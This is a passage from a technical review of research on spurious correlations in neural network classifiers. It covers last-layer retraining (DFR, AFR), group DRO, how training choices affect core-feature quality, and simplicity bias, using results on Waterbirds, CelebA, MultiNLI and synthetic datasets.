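The CelebA results are consistent with its group sizes. Only about 2% of the men in the held-out data are blond (182 of 8,458), so being a man predicts "not blond" even without information about the hair, and a last layer fitted to these data can use that. Balancing the classes, so that blond people make up half of the data instead of 15%, raises the share of men who are blond to about 11%, and balancing the groups raises it to 50%. Worst-group accuracy rises in the same order, from 41.9% with the original data to 73.7% with balanced classes and 87.0% with balanced groups. In the earlier two-feature example, balancing the classes would change only the constant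 term, and removing the weight on the spurious feature would require balanced groups.

The other benchmarks fit this account. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing. In the Waterbirds held-out data, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The groups don't have to be perfectly balanced for retraining to help. When LaBonte and colleagues replaced three quarters of the worst-group examples in DFR's balanced set with others from the same class, leaving for instance 23 blond men instead of 92, they still got 67% of the improvement on average.

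They also divided the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. On every benchmark except MultiNLI, this beat class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 points of worst-group accuracy. They called it a "free lunch" because it used no extra data or labels. This result is harder to explain than their others, because both parts had the same imbalance between groups.

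Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed in the same year, also does without group labels for the retraining data. It refits the last layer on held-out data with the same skew as the training set, but examples that the original network got wrong count for more. As Hill and colleagues state it, the weight of example i is

ωᵢ = β exp(−γpᵢ) / (sum of the same expression over all held-out examples)

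where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that label's class, and γ ≥ 0 is a setting to tune. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. With γ = 4, to pick a value for illustration, an example with pᵢ = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as one from the same class with pᵢ = 0.95. Blond men tend to have low values of pᵢ, so they gain weight even though nobody has labelled them as a group.

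Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain why retraining on skewed data helps. Their first hypothesis was based on *neural collapse*, the tendency of a class's training examples to end up with nearly identical representations late in training. This shared representation would lie close to the majority group, so the last layer would never learn to handle the minority. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, and a layer fitted to them by gradient descent would move toward the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, that boundary is also the best one for the worst-performing group.

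Their experiments did not support this. They measured collapse by the spread of representations within classes relative to the spread between classes. Under collapse this ratio should fall to zero, but it did not on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training, and it was similar on training and held-out data. The last layer was still far from the maximum-distance boundary after ten times the usual number of retraining steps. A group's smallest distance from the boundary also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

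They then set the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to values between 0.05 and 1, separately for the first training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data had a better ratio than the training data, and it hurt when the ratio was worse. Across these ratios, the accuracy of a retrained last layer correlated with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but only 0.35 on CelebA for one of the ratios. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance is not always best.

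In this account, AFR works because its weights indirectly balance the groups. The "free lunch" on CelebA and CivilComments owes much to a poor baseline, because LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in a way that harms a whole network during long training but not a linear layer. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues point to the better balance of the validation data, which explains the results in the table but not the gain from a random split of the training set. In a few cases on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining also beat every fully trained network despite equal balance, so the particular examples in the held-out set may matter too.

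Balanced data explains why the new weights differ from the old ones, but it cannot supply features that the extractor lacks. The pretrained BERT-Base that scored 37.4% on MultiNLI also had its last layer trained on balanced data. Hill and colleagues' comparison is evidence that the features were present. On CivilComments, a network with only its last layer retrained at a good ratio performed nearly the same as one trained entirely at that ratio. If training at a poor ratio had produced much worse core features, the retrained network should have done much worse. These networks were also pretrained. Hill and colleagues still regard how standard training comes to learn both kinds of feature as an open question.

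Some examples do seem impossible to learn by changing only the last layer. In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues adjusted that layer using only held-out examples that the network had misclassified or found hardest. On MultiNLI, the adjusted network's accuracy on those same examples was as low as 0%. They take this as evidence that the examples are too difficult to learn without changing the features, though mislabelled examples would have a similar effect.

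### Reliance that remains after retraining

Higher worst-group accuracy does not mean that the new layer ignores the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined this with the task of distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. Coloured patches appeared in 46% of the benign training pictures and in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group of malignant pictures with patches, they pasted patches into 60 malignant pictures for retraining and 479 for testing. The table shows the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 after standard training and after DFR.

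| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on the group that had been worst improved by 21 points, but much of this gain seems to come from the network answering "malignant" more often. Among pictures without a patch, accuracy rose by 21 points for malignant lesions but fell by 17 for benign ones, so the average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The training set has more than seven benign pictures for every malignant one, so the original network leaned toward "benign", and retraining on balanced data removed that tendency. The patch can hardly have caused the original errors on malignant lesions, since the network did equally badly on them with and without it.

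After DFR, accuracy was 13 points higher for malignant lesions with a patch than for those without one, and the same gap for benign lesions was 18 points. A classifier that ignored patches should show no such gap, unless the pictures with patches are easier for some other reason. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so the new layer could have learned a new shortcut during retraining, treating a pasted patch as a sign of "malignant" and a real one as a sign of "benign".

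Le and colleagues used *class activation maps* to look for remaining reliance on the patches. ResNet-50 averages its features over positions in the picture, so mapping each position's contribution to the score shows which regions raised it. In some benign pictures, the retrained model's map was strong on the lesion but still partly highlighted the patch. DFR had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero (65% on Waterbirds). This removed some entries of the feature vector that responded to patches and hardly at all to lesions. But some of the entries it kept responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch and to the patch in pictures with one, and a single weight cannot separate the two responses. These are a few selected pictures from one dataset, and Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

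The way researchers fit the last layer can also leave a bias, even if the features are good. The usual way to correct for a rare class without discarding data is to weight its examples by how rare they are. If it makes up 20% of the data, each of its examples counts four times as much as one from the other class. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that this is too little when retraining examples are scarce. They assumed that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud in the representation and that the layer minimizes squared error. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight that gives both classes the same error is then

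ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is zero and the formula gives the usual ratio. With a 20% class and five examples per feature (δ = 0.2), it gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no weight can equalize the errors.

Discarding examples until the classes are equal, as DFR does with groups, avoids this bias but makes the data scarcer. If the two clouds in the same example have centres two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding. Unlimited data would give 2.3%. The features are equally good in all three cases, so an imperfect result after retraining does not necessarily mean that the features are imperfect.

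In tests on real pictures, Stromberg and colleagues retrained on as few as 20 examples. When the task was to identify straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA pictures, the stronger weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual one. To apply the formula, they had to limit the count to the three directions that hold 99% of the variation in the representation. They studied rare classes, not spurious features, but small groups may well need extra weight for the same reason.

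*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* shows that logistic regression with an L2 penalty favours the few directions that hold most of the variation. If the background entry varies five times as widely as the bird entry, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is only 1/25 as large for the background. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the representation so that it varies equally in all directions and its entries are uncorrelated. Standardizing each entry separately, as DFR does, is not enough, because many correlated entries can still combine into one direction with much more variation than the others.

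The paper tested this on the representations of trained networks by fitting class-balanced last layers to the training data. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untreated representations and by 23.6 points over standardized ones. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature may not be among the dominant directions. Because whitening adds no information about the birds, the features needed for the extra 13.5 points were already in the representation, and the ordinary fit had not used them.

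Whitening also improved DFR, but only on Waterbirds. The validation set there was as skewed as the training set and contained just 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample had 52 pictures. Many final layers can fit so few pictures, and which one is chosen depends heavily on the penalty. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may not find the best linear classifier for a given representation. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore closer to a lower limit on the accuracy the features allow than to a measurement of it.

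## How training choices change the quality of core features

Researchers can also use DFR to compare training methods. Izmailov and colleagues measure *feature quality* as worst-group accuracy after DFR. Because every network gets a new last layer fitted to the same balanced data, any clear difference in this accuracy should come from the extractors. In the two-entry example, a last layer with weights 1 and 3 and one with weights 1 and 0 give very different worst-group accuracy before DFR but equal feature quality, since DFR would replace both with the same new layer.

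Differences of one or two points in measured feature quality mean little. DFR may not find the best last layer, and the feature quality of a ResNet-50 after standard training on Waterbirds ranges from 91% to 94% across the paper's experiments.

Izmailov and colleagues added two datasets to the four benchmarks. The images in both new datasets look unlike those in ImageNet, so networks have to learn more from the new data. One dataset contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, grouped by region of the world, and only 2% of the training images come from Africa. The other contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The spurious feature is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and most of the positive images show one.

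### Standard training and group DRO

Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss. The form used here adds C/√n to each group's average loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C sets how much extra weight small groups get. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with that of standard training. For group DRO, Izmailov and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

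| Benchmark | Standard | Group DRO | Standard, after DFR | Group DRO, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO's 22-point lead over standard training disappears once both networks have a new last layer. If group DRO had learned a much better representation of the birds, it should have stayed ahead. Two simpler methods, one that draws each class equally often during training and one that draws each group equally often, gave similar results. After DFR, none of the methods beat standard training by more than 2 points on these benchmarks.

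DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. DFR did help on the satellite images, but there the new layer also adapts to pictures from later years. Group DRO networks that trained to the end often had good features but poor last layers. DFR raised them from 68.5% to 88.2% on Waterbirds and from 66.3% to 90.4% on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better. Group DRO may still improve the features slightly. On CivilComments, its own last layer reached 80.4%, so its features allow at least that much, compared with 78.8% from standard features.

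Training with group DRO can change the representation in a way that helps even an ordinary last layer. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained one ResNet-50 in the standard way and another with group DRO, then fitted the same kind of ordinary last layer to both. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.6% with the standard extractor and 73.8% with the group DRO extractor. On CelebA it was 39.6% and 47.0%.

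An ordinary last-layer fit can come to rely more on the bird without any gain in feature quality. This happens if the bird accounts for more of the variation in the representation than before, even if a balanced fit could already have decoded it equally well. Fitting balanced last layers to both extractors would test this explanation. In the same paper, DFR on a standard extractor reached 81.2% on Waterbirds and 85.1% on CelebA, so a better last layer still helped more than a better extractor.

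### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network affects the quality of core features much more than the training objective does. Izmailov and colleagues applied standard training to 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and the X-rays, varying the architecture and pretraining. On three of the datasets, feature quality rose almost linearly with mean accuracy. The linear fit accounted for nearly all the variation between models on Waterbirds and CelebA (r² = 1.0 after rounding) and for most of it on the satellite images (0.8). On Waterbirds, each extra point of mean accuracy was associated with about 4 more points of feature quality. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same pattern.

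Part of this relation is expected, because the background alone gives 95% accuracy on Waterbirds and a network can only go much higher by recognizing birds. The models with the best ordinary accuracy also tended to have the most pretraining, so the relation does not show that every way of raising accuracy would improve the core features.

Worst-group accuracy before DFR was a less reliable guide to the quality of core features than overall accuracy was. Many of the Waterbirds models scored around 20% on their worst group even though their overall accuracy clearly differed. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy before DFR, at 51%, but was not among the most accurate models overall.

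The X-rays are the exception, with an r² of only 0.2, but feature quality is harder to measure there. The dataset seems to contain no healthy patients with a chest drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced set and fitted the new last layer to all the validation images. A network that treats the drain as a sign of disease also need not do worse on the other groups. Because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones, they measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, instead of accuracy. They calculated it separately for sick patients with and without a drain and took the lower value. DFR raised this value only from 68.8% to 71.6%, perhaps because the original last layers already weighted the features well.

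Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from five starting points to isolate the effect of pretraining. DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins pretrain a network without labels by teaching it to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. The table shows feature quality, which is measured as AUC for the X-rays.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | X-rays |
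|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 86% | 28% | 69% |
| ImageNet with labels | 94% | 88% | 44% | 73% |
| ImageNet, DINO | 89% | 89% | 40% | 74% |
| ImageNet, SimCLR | 85% | 89% | 41% | 72% |
| ImageNet, Barlow Twins | 88% | 87% | 45% | 68% |

Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones lowered accuracy by about 38 points on Waterbirds but only 2 on CelebA. One likely reason is that CelebA has over thirty times as many training images. Pretraining with labels was clearly best only on Waterbirds, where features from pretraining alone already do well. On MultiNLI, a BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages reached 72%, close to the English version's 73.8%, so the choice of pretraining text mattered far less than whether the model was pretrained at all.

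The highest scores came from ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet. ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after a second stage of pretraining on ordinary ImageNet. The 94.3% given earlier for Waterbirds appears to belong to a version without that stage. ConvNeXt Small reached 50.6% on the satellite images, 9 points more than the ResNet-50.

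### Weight decay, early stopping and augmentation

*Weight decay* shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings, about 5 points below the best, but the highest feature quality. Weight decay evidently reduced the last layer's reliance on gender without improving the representation of hair colour. Some weight decay seemed to improve the features only on the satellite images.

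Too much of it can damage them, as the next table shows for BERT on MultiNLI. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy of a balanced last layer that predicts whether the second sentence contains a negation word.

| Weight decay | Worst group, before DFR | Worst group, after DFR | Negation word, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
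| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |

At a setting of 3, the core feature became harder to decode and the spurious one became easier. This means the model learned the core feature less well, whereas the 5-point loss on CelebA came from how the model used the features it had learned.

*Early stopping* ends training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set is highest. It raised worst-group accuracy from 46.1% to 76.8% for a network trained by sampling both CelebA classes equally often. After DFR, the two versions scored 88.3% and 89.6%. In standard training, feature quality nearly reached its final level within five passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even where the original classifier's worst-group accuracy kept falling. Late training thus seems to shift weight toward the spurious feature while leaving the core feature in place. Group DRO's features deteriorated somewhat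 on Waterbirds during long training, but much less than its worst-group accuracy did.

*Data augmentation*, which randomly alters the training pictures, can raise or lower feature quality. AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of a picture, gave the best features on all four image datasets, but training without augmentation was nearly as good on all of them except the X-rays. MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered feature quality on the satellite images from 42% to 30%, possibly because blending obscures fine detail.

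Random Erasing, which covers a rectangle of the picture with grey, reduced feature quality on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, which would push the network toward the background. They note that the background was also decoded most accurately from this network, at 91.8% compared with 91.4% without augmentation. But the 91.4% figure varied by half a point between runs, so the difference is weak support for their explanation.

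### How decodable the spurious feature is

A last layer can also be trained on balanced data to predict the spurious feature, such as background or gender, instead of the label. On MultiNLI, training on skewed data made negation words easier to decode from BERT-Base. The other three language models showed the same change, with increases from 2 points (DeBERTa-Large) to 23 (BERT-Large). Waterbirds and the satellite images showed no consistent change. On CelebA, gender became *less* decodable in many of the models, although the resulting classifiers still relied on it.

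A representation can also make both the spurious feature and the core feature easy to decode. Octadion and colleagues tested DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. A linear classifier using DINOv2's representation detected the background of Waterbirds pictures with an AUC of 96.1%, and DFR on the same representation reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%.

### Methods that aim for better features

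Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any method learns clearly better core features than standard training when the network and its starting weights stay the same. One candidate they named was Rich Feature Construction, which Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, designed to make a network learn features that standard training would leave out. It works in rounds:

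1. Train a network in the standard way, then divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from random weights to minimize the larger of the average losses on the two sets. The first network's features are not enough for this, because they fail on the second set.
3. Divide the examples again according to the new network's errors, add the resulting sets to the list, and repeat for as many rounds as desired.
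4. Train a final extractor with one linear last layer per earlier network, so that each layer reproduces the predictions of its network. The extractor must then represent the features of all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital not included in the training data. They froze the feature extractors and fitted last layers with three methods that favour features whose relation to the label is stable across the training hospitals. Accuracy was 69.6% with standard features and about 78% with features from two rounds of the method. The standard deviation over five runs fell from over 10 points to between 2 and 3. A third round reduced accuracy to about 73% because the features it added were weaker and had to fit into a representation of the same size.

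Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues' view that standard training already learns enough. But the two tests fitted the last layer to different data. Rosenfeld and colleagues used labelled pictures from the test domain, while Zhang and colleagues used only data from the training hospitals. The standard extractor could therefore have contained a useful feature that the last layer didn't use because it didn't improve the fit to the training hospitals. The result shows that the new features were more useful to a last layer fitted without data from the test hospital, but not necessarily that they were of higher quality.

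Their other experiment shows that rich features do not fix a classifier by themselves. In this version of the coloured-digit task, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. On frozen features from two rounds, six robustness methods scored between 68.4% and 70.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. A last layer fitted in the standard way to the same features scored 35.6%, because colour was still the better predictor in training. (Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for this task using the test data, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.)

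A simpler way to collect more features is to train several networks that differ only in their random seed and concatenate their representations. Zhang and Bottou (2022) did this in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, and the joint representation did substantially better on new distributions than a single network of the same total size. They argue that nothing in a single training run favors accumulating features that do not improve performance on the training data. FeAT, a later method, is also designed to add new features while keeping the old ones.

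A change to the optimizer gives a more direct answer to the open question. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

where L is the loss, η the size of the step and ρ the distance of the trial move. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, compared it with ordinary gradient descent on the same pretrained ResNet-18. They fitted linear classifiers to balanced data and measured the average error, not the error on the worst group.

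| Feature | Gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (Waterbirds, core) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Background (Waterbirds, spurious) | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Hair colour (CelebA, core) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Gender (CelebA, spurious) | 20.9% | 15.1% |

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) cut the error in decoding the core feature by a third for birds and a fifth for hair colour, and it also made the spurious features easier to decode. The gain for birds is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the error fell or stayed the same for both core and spurious features on all four datasets. In a small artificial task, Springer and colleagues traced the effect to two mechanisms. SAM evens out the influence of training examples, and it slows further learning of features the network has already learned well, which leaves more opportunity to learn the others.

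Training methods can make a larger difference in networks with a small representation and no pretraining. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as a spurious feature at a correlation strength of 95%. The representation had only four entries, two for the disease and two for sex. After standard training, a 30-nearest-neighbour classifier using only the disease entries predicted the disease with 68% accuracy and sex with 85%. Sampling the rare combinations of disease and sex more often during training changed these accuracies to 76% and 67%. Also penalizing statistical dependence between the disease and sex entries changed them to 80% and 54%.

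Here, balancing the training data improved the features themselves, which it hardly did in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments. A feature vector with only two entries has little room for the disease if it already encodes sex, whereas the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50 can hold both. The balanced networks had the same AUC of 88% with and without the penalty on test images in which disease and sex were unrelated, so the classifiers' scores did not show all of the difference in their features.

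### Results with newer networks

Better pretrained networks have raised scores further. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) applied DFR to three sizes of DINOv2 in *A²*. They kept the pretrained extractor frozen, so the results reflect the quality of the pretrained features, not what training on skewed data adds. They used Waterbirds, two versions of Spawrious (dog pictures with misleading backgrounds), and photographs of cats and dogs in varying contexts.

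| DINOv2 model | Waterbirds | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (21 million parameters) | 90.4% | 74.9% | 49.9% | 54.5% |
| Base (86 million) | 94.0% | 84.5% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Giant (1.1 billion) | 96.4% | 89.9% | 73.9% | 74.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rises with model size on every benchmark, but only Waterbirds is nearly solved. Part of the remaining error comes from how the model represents the whole picture. Rammohan and colleagues cropped each picture around the regions the small model attended to most, then applied DFR to that model's representations of the crops. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 88.8% on the one-to-one version of Spawrious and from 49.9% to 64.6% on the many-to-many version. The extractor could evidently represent the dogs better than it did when processing the whole scene.

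Current models can exceed DFR's scores. On the cats and dogs, OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with captions, reached 88.8% without any training on the task, compared with 74.2% for DFR on the largest DINOv2. On Waterbirds, OpenCLIP reached only 46.9%. No network is best for every core feature. In Octadion and colleagues' experiments, DINOv2 had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but a CLIP model, also pretrained on pictures and captions, was best on CelebA with 90.5%. Newer features do not always help. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), Automatic Feature Reweighting scored 88.9% on Waterbirds with a CLIP model, slightly below its published 90.4% with a ResNet-50.

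The ResNet-50 scores on Waterbirds that many papers still compare against, 90.6% for group DRO and 92.9% for DFR, are out of date. The base DINOv2 model with DFR beats both, and the giant model reaches 92.8% with a plain last layer fitted without group labels. ConvNeXt Large's 2022 scores, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, are still higher than the best DFR results in both of these 2026 comparisons, which cover only images. For text, DeBERTa-Large scored 84.8% on MultiNLI in 2022, well above the 77.7% that group DRO reached with BERT.

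High scores on Waterbirds can also depend on the bird's position, which is near the centre in most pictures. Rammohan and colleagues tested a vision transformer that had learned during training which parts of the picture to attend to. Its worst-group accuracy was 96.1%, but it was 18 points lower on pictures with the bird away from the centre.

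## When an easy spurious feature suppresses the core one

In most of the experiments so far, a new last layer could recover much of the core feature from a network that had relied on a shortcut. But with artificial data, researchers can set how easy each feature is to learn and how well it predicts the label, and some settings make the core feature hard to decode.

An easy feature *suppresses* a core feature if training on the easy one leaves the core one harder to decode than in a baseline network. The baseline can be a network trained without the easy feature, or the same network before training. The untrained network is the stricter baseline. Random weights preserve a good deal of information about an image, so if a feature falls below its untrained level, training has made it harder to decode.

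### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen made pictures of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, from random weights to name one of these properties. Then they froze the networks and fitted linear decoders to pictures in which the three properties were unrelated, so that a decoder for shape could not succeed by using colour.

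Decoders could identify colour perfectly from both networks before any training. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both. In another dataset, small copies of one letter form the outline of a large one. Decoders identified either letter with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% by chance.

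In the main experiment, two properties predicted the label equally well. For example, all triangles, and only triangles, might be red. After training, colour was always much more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was always much more decodable than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. The less decodable property sometimes fell below its untrained level, even though it predicted every label correctly. This happened to shape in two AlexNet layers and in ResNet-50's final representation, and to texture in one AlexNet layer. Shape could be either suppressed or dominant, so suppression depends on how hard a feature is relative to its competitor.

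The outcome changed when only one property predicted the label perfectly and another matched the label in 10% to 90% of the pictures. Training never made the perfect predictor less decodable, but it usually made the other property less decodable, by about the same amount at most correlation strengths. In these tests, an imperfect spurious feature did not suppress a core feature that predicted the label perfectly.

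### When the core feature is harder but more reliable

Hermann and Lampinen also built a dataset whose inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. The first 16 elements contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute. The other 16 contained an XOR feature, which is 1 when exactly one of two particular elements is 1. Neither element is informative by itself, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute XOR. The XOR feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the easy feature agreed with it between 50% and 100% of the time.

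A five-layer network trained on 256 examples used the XOR feature when the easy feature was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more. An ideal classifier would follow the XOR feature whenever the two disagreed, because the log-odds calculation used earlier for the bird and its background gives XOR a weight of ln 9 = 2.20 and the easy feature only ln 4 = 1.39.

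The XOR feature could be reliably decoded from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it. The error was therefore largely a failure to learn the feature, which a new last layer could not have fixed. A shortage of data alone does not explain this failure, since 256 examples were enough to learn XOR when the easy feature was uninformative.

The network might still have represented XOR in a form that a linear decoder cannot use. To check, Hermann and Lampinen fitted decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units to 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better than linear decoders fitted to the same examples, and their accuracy also dropped sharply as the easy feature became more predictive. Single input elements remained decodable with about 80% accuracy, but if the errors are independent, computing XOR from two decoded elements gives an accuracy of only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

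The order in which the network learns the features may partly explain the suppression. In a run where the easy feature agreed with the label 65% of the time, it was about 75% decodable before training, while XOR was not decodable at all. The network learned the easy feature first and used it less as it learned XOR, but it still used XOR less than XOR's 90% reliability would justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how predictive a feature is and how available it is to the network, and also found that availability can outweigh predictiveness.

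### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) report the most extreme results in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because the two classes alternate in five bands along a line. One dataset had 50 features, one linear and the rest 5-slab, and each alone was enough to classify every example.

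To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, Shah and colleagues shuffled its values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all 49 slabs at once left the networks' predictions unchanged and hardly altered their scores. The result was the same with 249 slabs. Yet networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples.

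They repeated the test with pictures that were half handwritten digit (from the MNIST dataset) and half photograph (from CIFAR-10). One class joined a zero to a car, and the other joined a one to a truck. Four types of network, including ResNet-50, relied only on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

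Networks can rely on a simple feature alone even when it is less accurate than a complex one. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every 7-slab feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples.

Shuffling shows which features affect the output, but not which are decodable, so these experiments don't establish whether the networks failed to learn the complex features or learned them but didn't use them.

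### Fitting a new last layer to the same kind of pictures

Kirichenko and colleagues studied that question with the two-part pictures, which they call Dominoes. The top half was again a zero or a one. The bottom half, the core feature, came in three versions: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress (from Fashion-MNIST), and a car or a truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, with the top digit agreeing with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures, and then fitted a new last layer to balanced data.

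At 100% correlation, the original networks scored 0% on their worst group in all three versions, which agrees with Shah and colleagues. But the new last layer reached 99% worst-group accuracy on the 7s and 9s and also did well on the clothing. Only the cars and trucks remained hard to decode. At 99% and 95% correlation, the new last layer came close in all three versions to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, which Kirichenko and colleagues used as the measure of the best attainable.

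A further control weakens the result for clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, without the bottom halves of the pictures, and then fitted a last layer to complete, balanced pictures. This control reached 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothing and 61.4% for the vehicles. At a correlation strength of 100%, the networks trained on complete pictures did about as well as the control on clothing and vehicles. Features learned for telling zeros from ones can therefore account for the good result on clothing, and only the 7s and 9s give clear evidence that a network learned a core feature it did not need. At 99% and 95%, the networks trained on complete pictures beat the control in all three versions.

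Other work supports the view that the networks did not learn the photographs well. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports signs that networks trained on such digit-and-photograph pictures lose even the features provided by their random starting weights. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used a form of gradient descent that works in rounds and is meant to make networks learn more features. The middle layers of networks from late rounds encoded the photographs substantially better than those of networks from early rounds. The information was thus available to learn, and changing the training helped the networks represent it.

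### Learned, but with few copies or little variation

A core feature can also be present in a network's representation but take up far fewer entries than the spurious one. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) suggested that this could reconcile the conflicting evidence. They trained a small network to distinguish the digits 1 and 5, with colour as the shortcut. Of the 32 entries in its representation, 26 correlated at more than 90% with colour and only 4 with shape. Accuracy was 99.9% on pictures like those in training and 59.1% when the colours were random.

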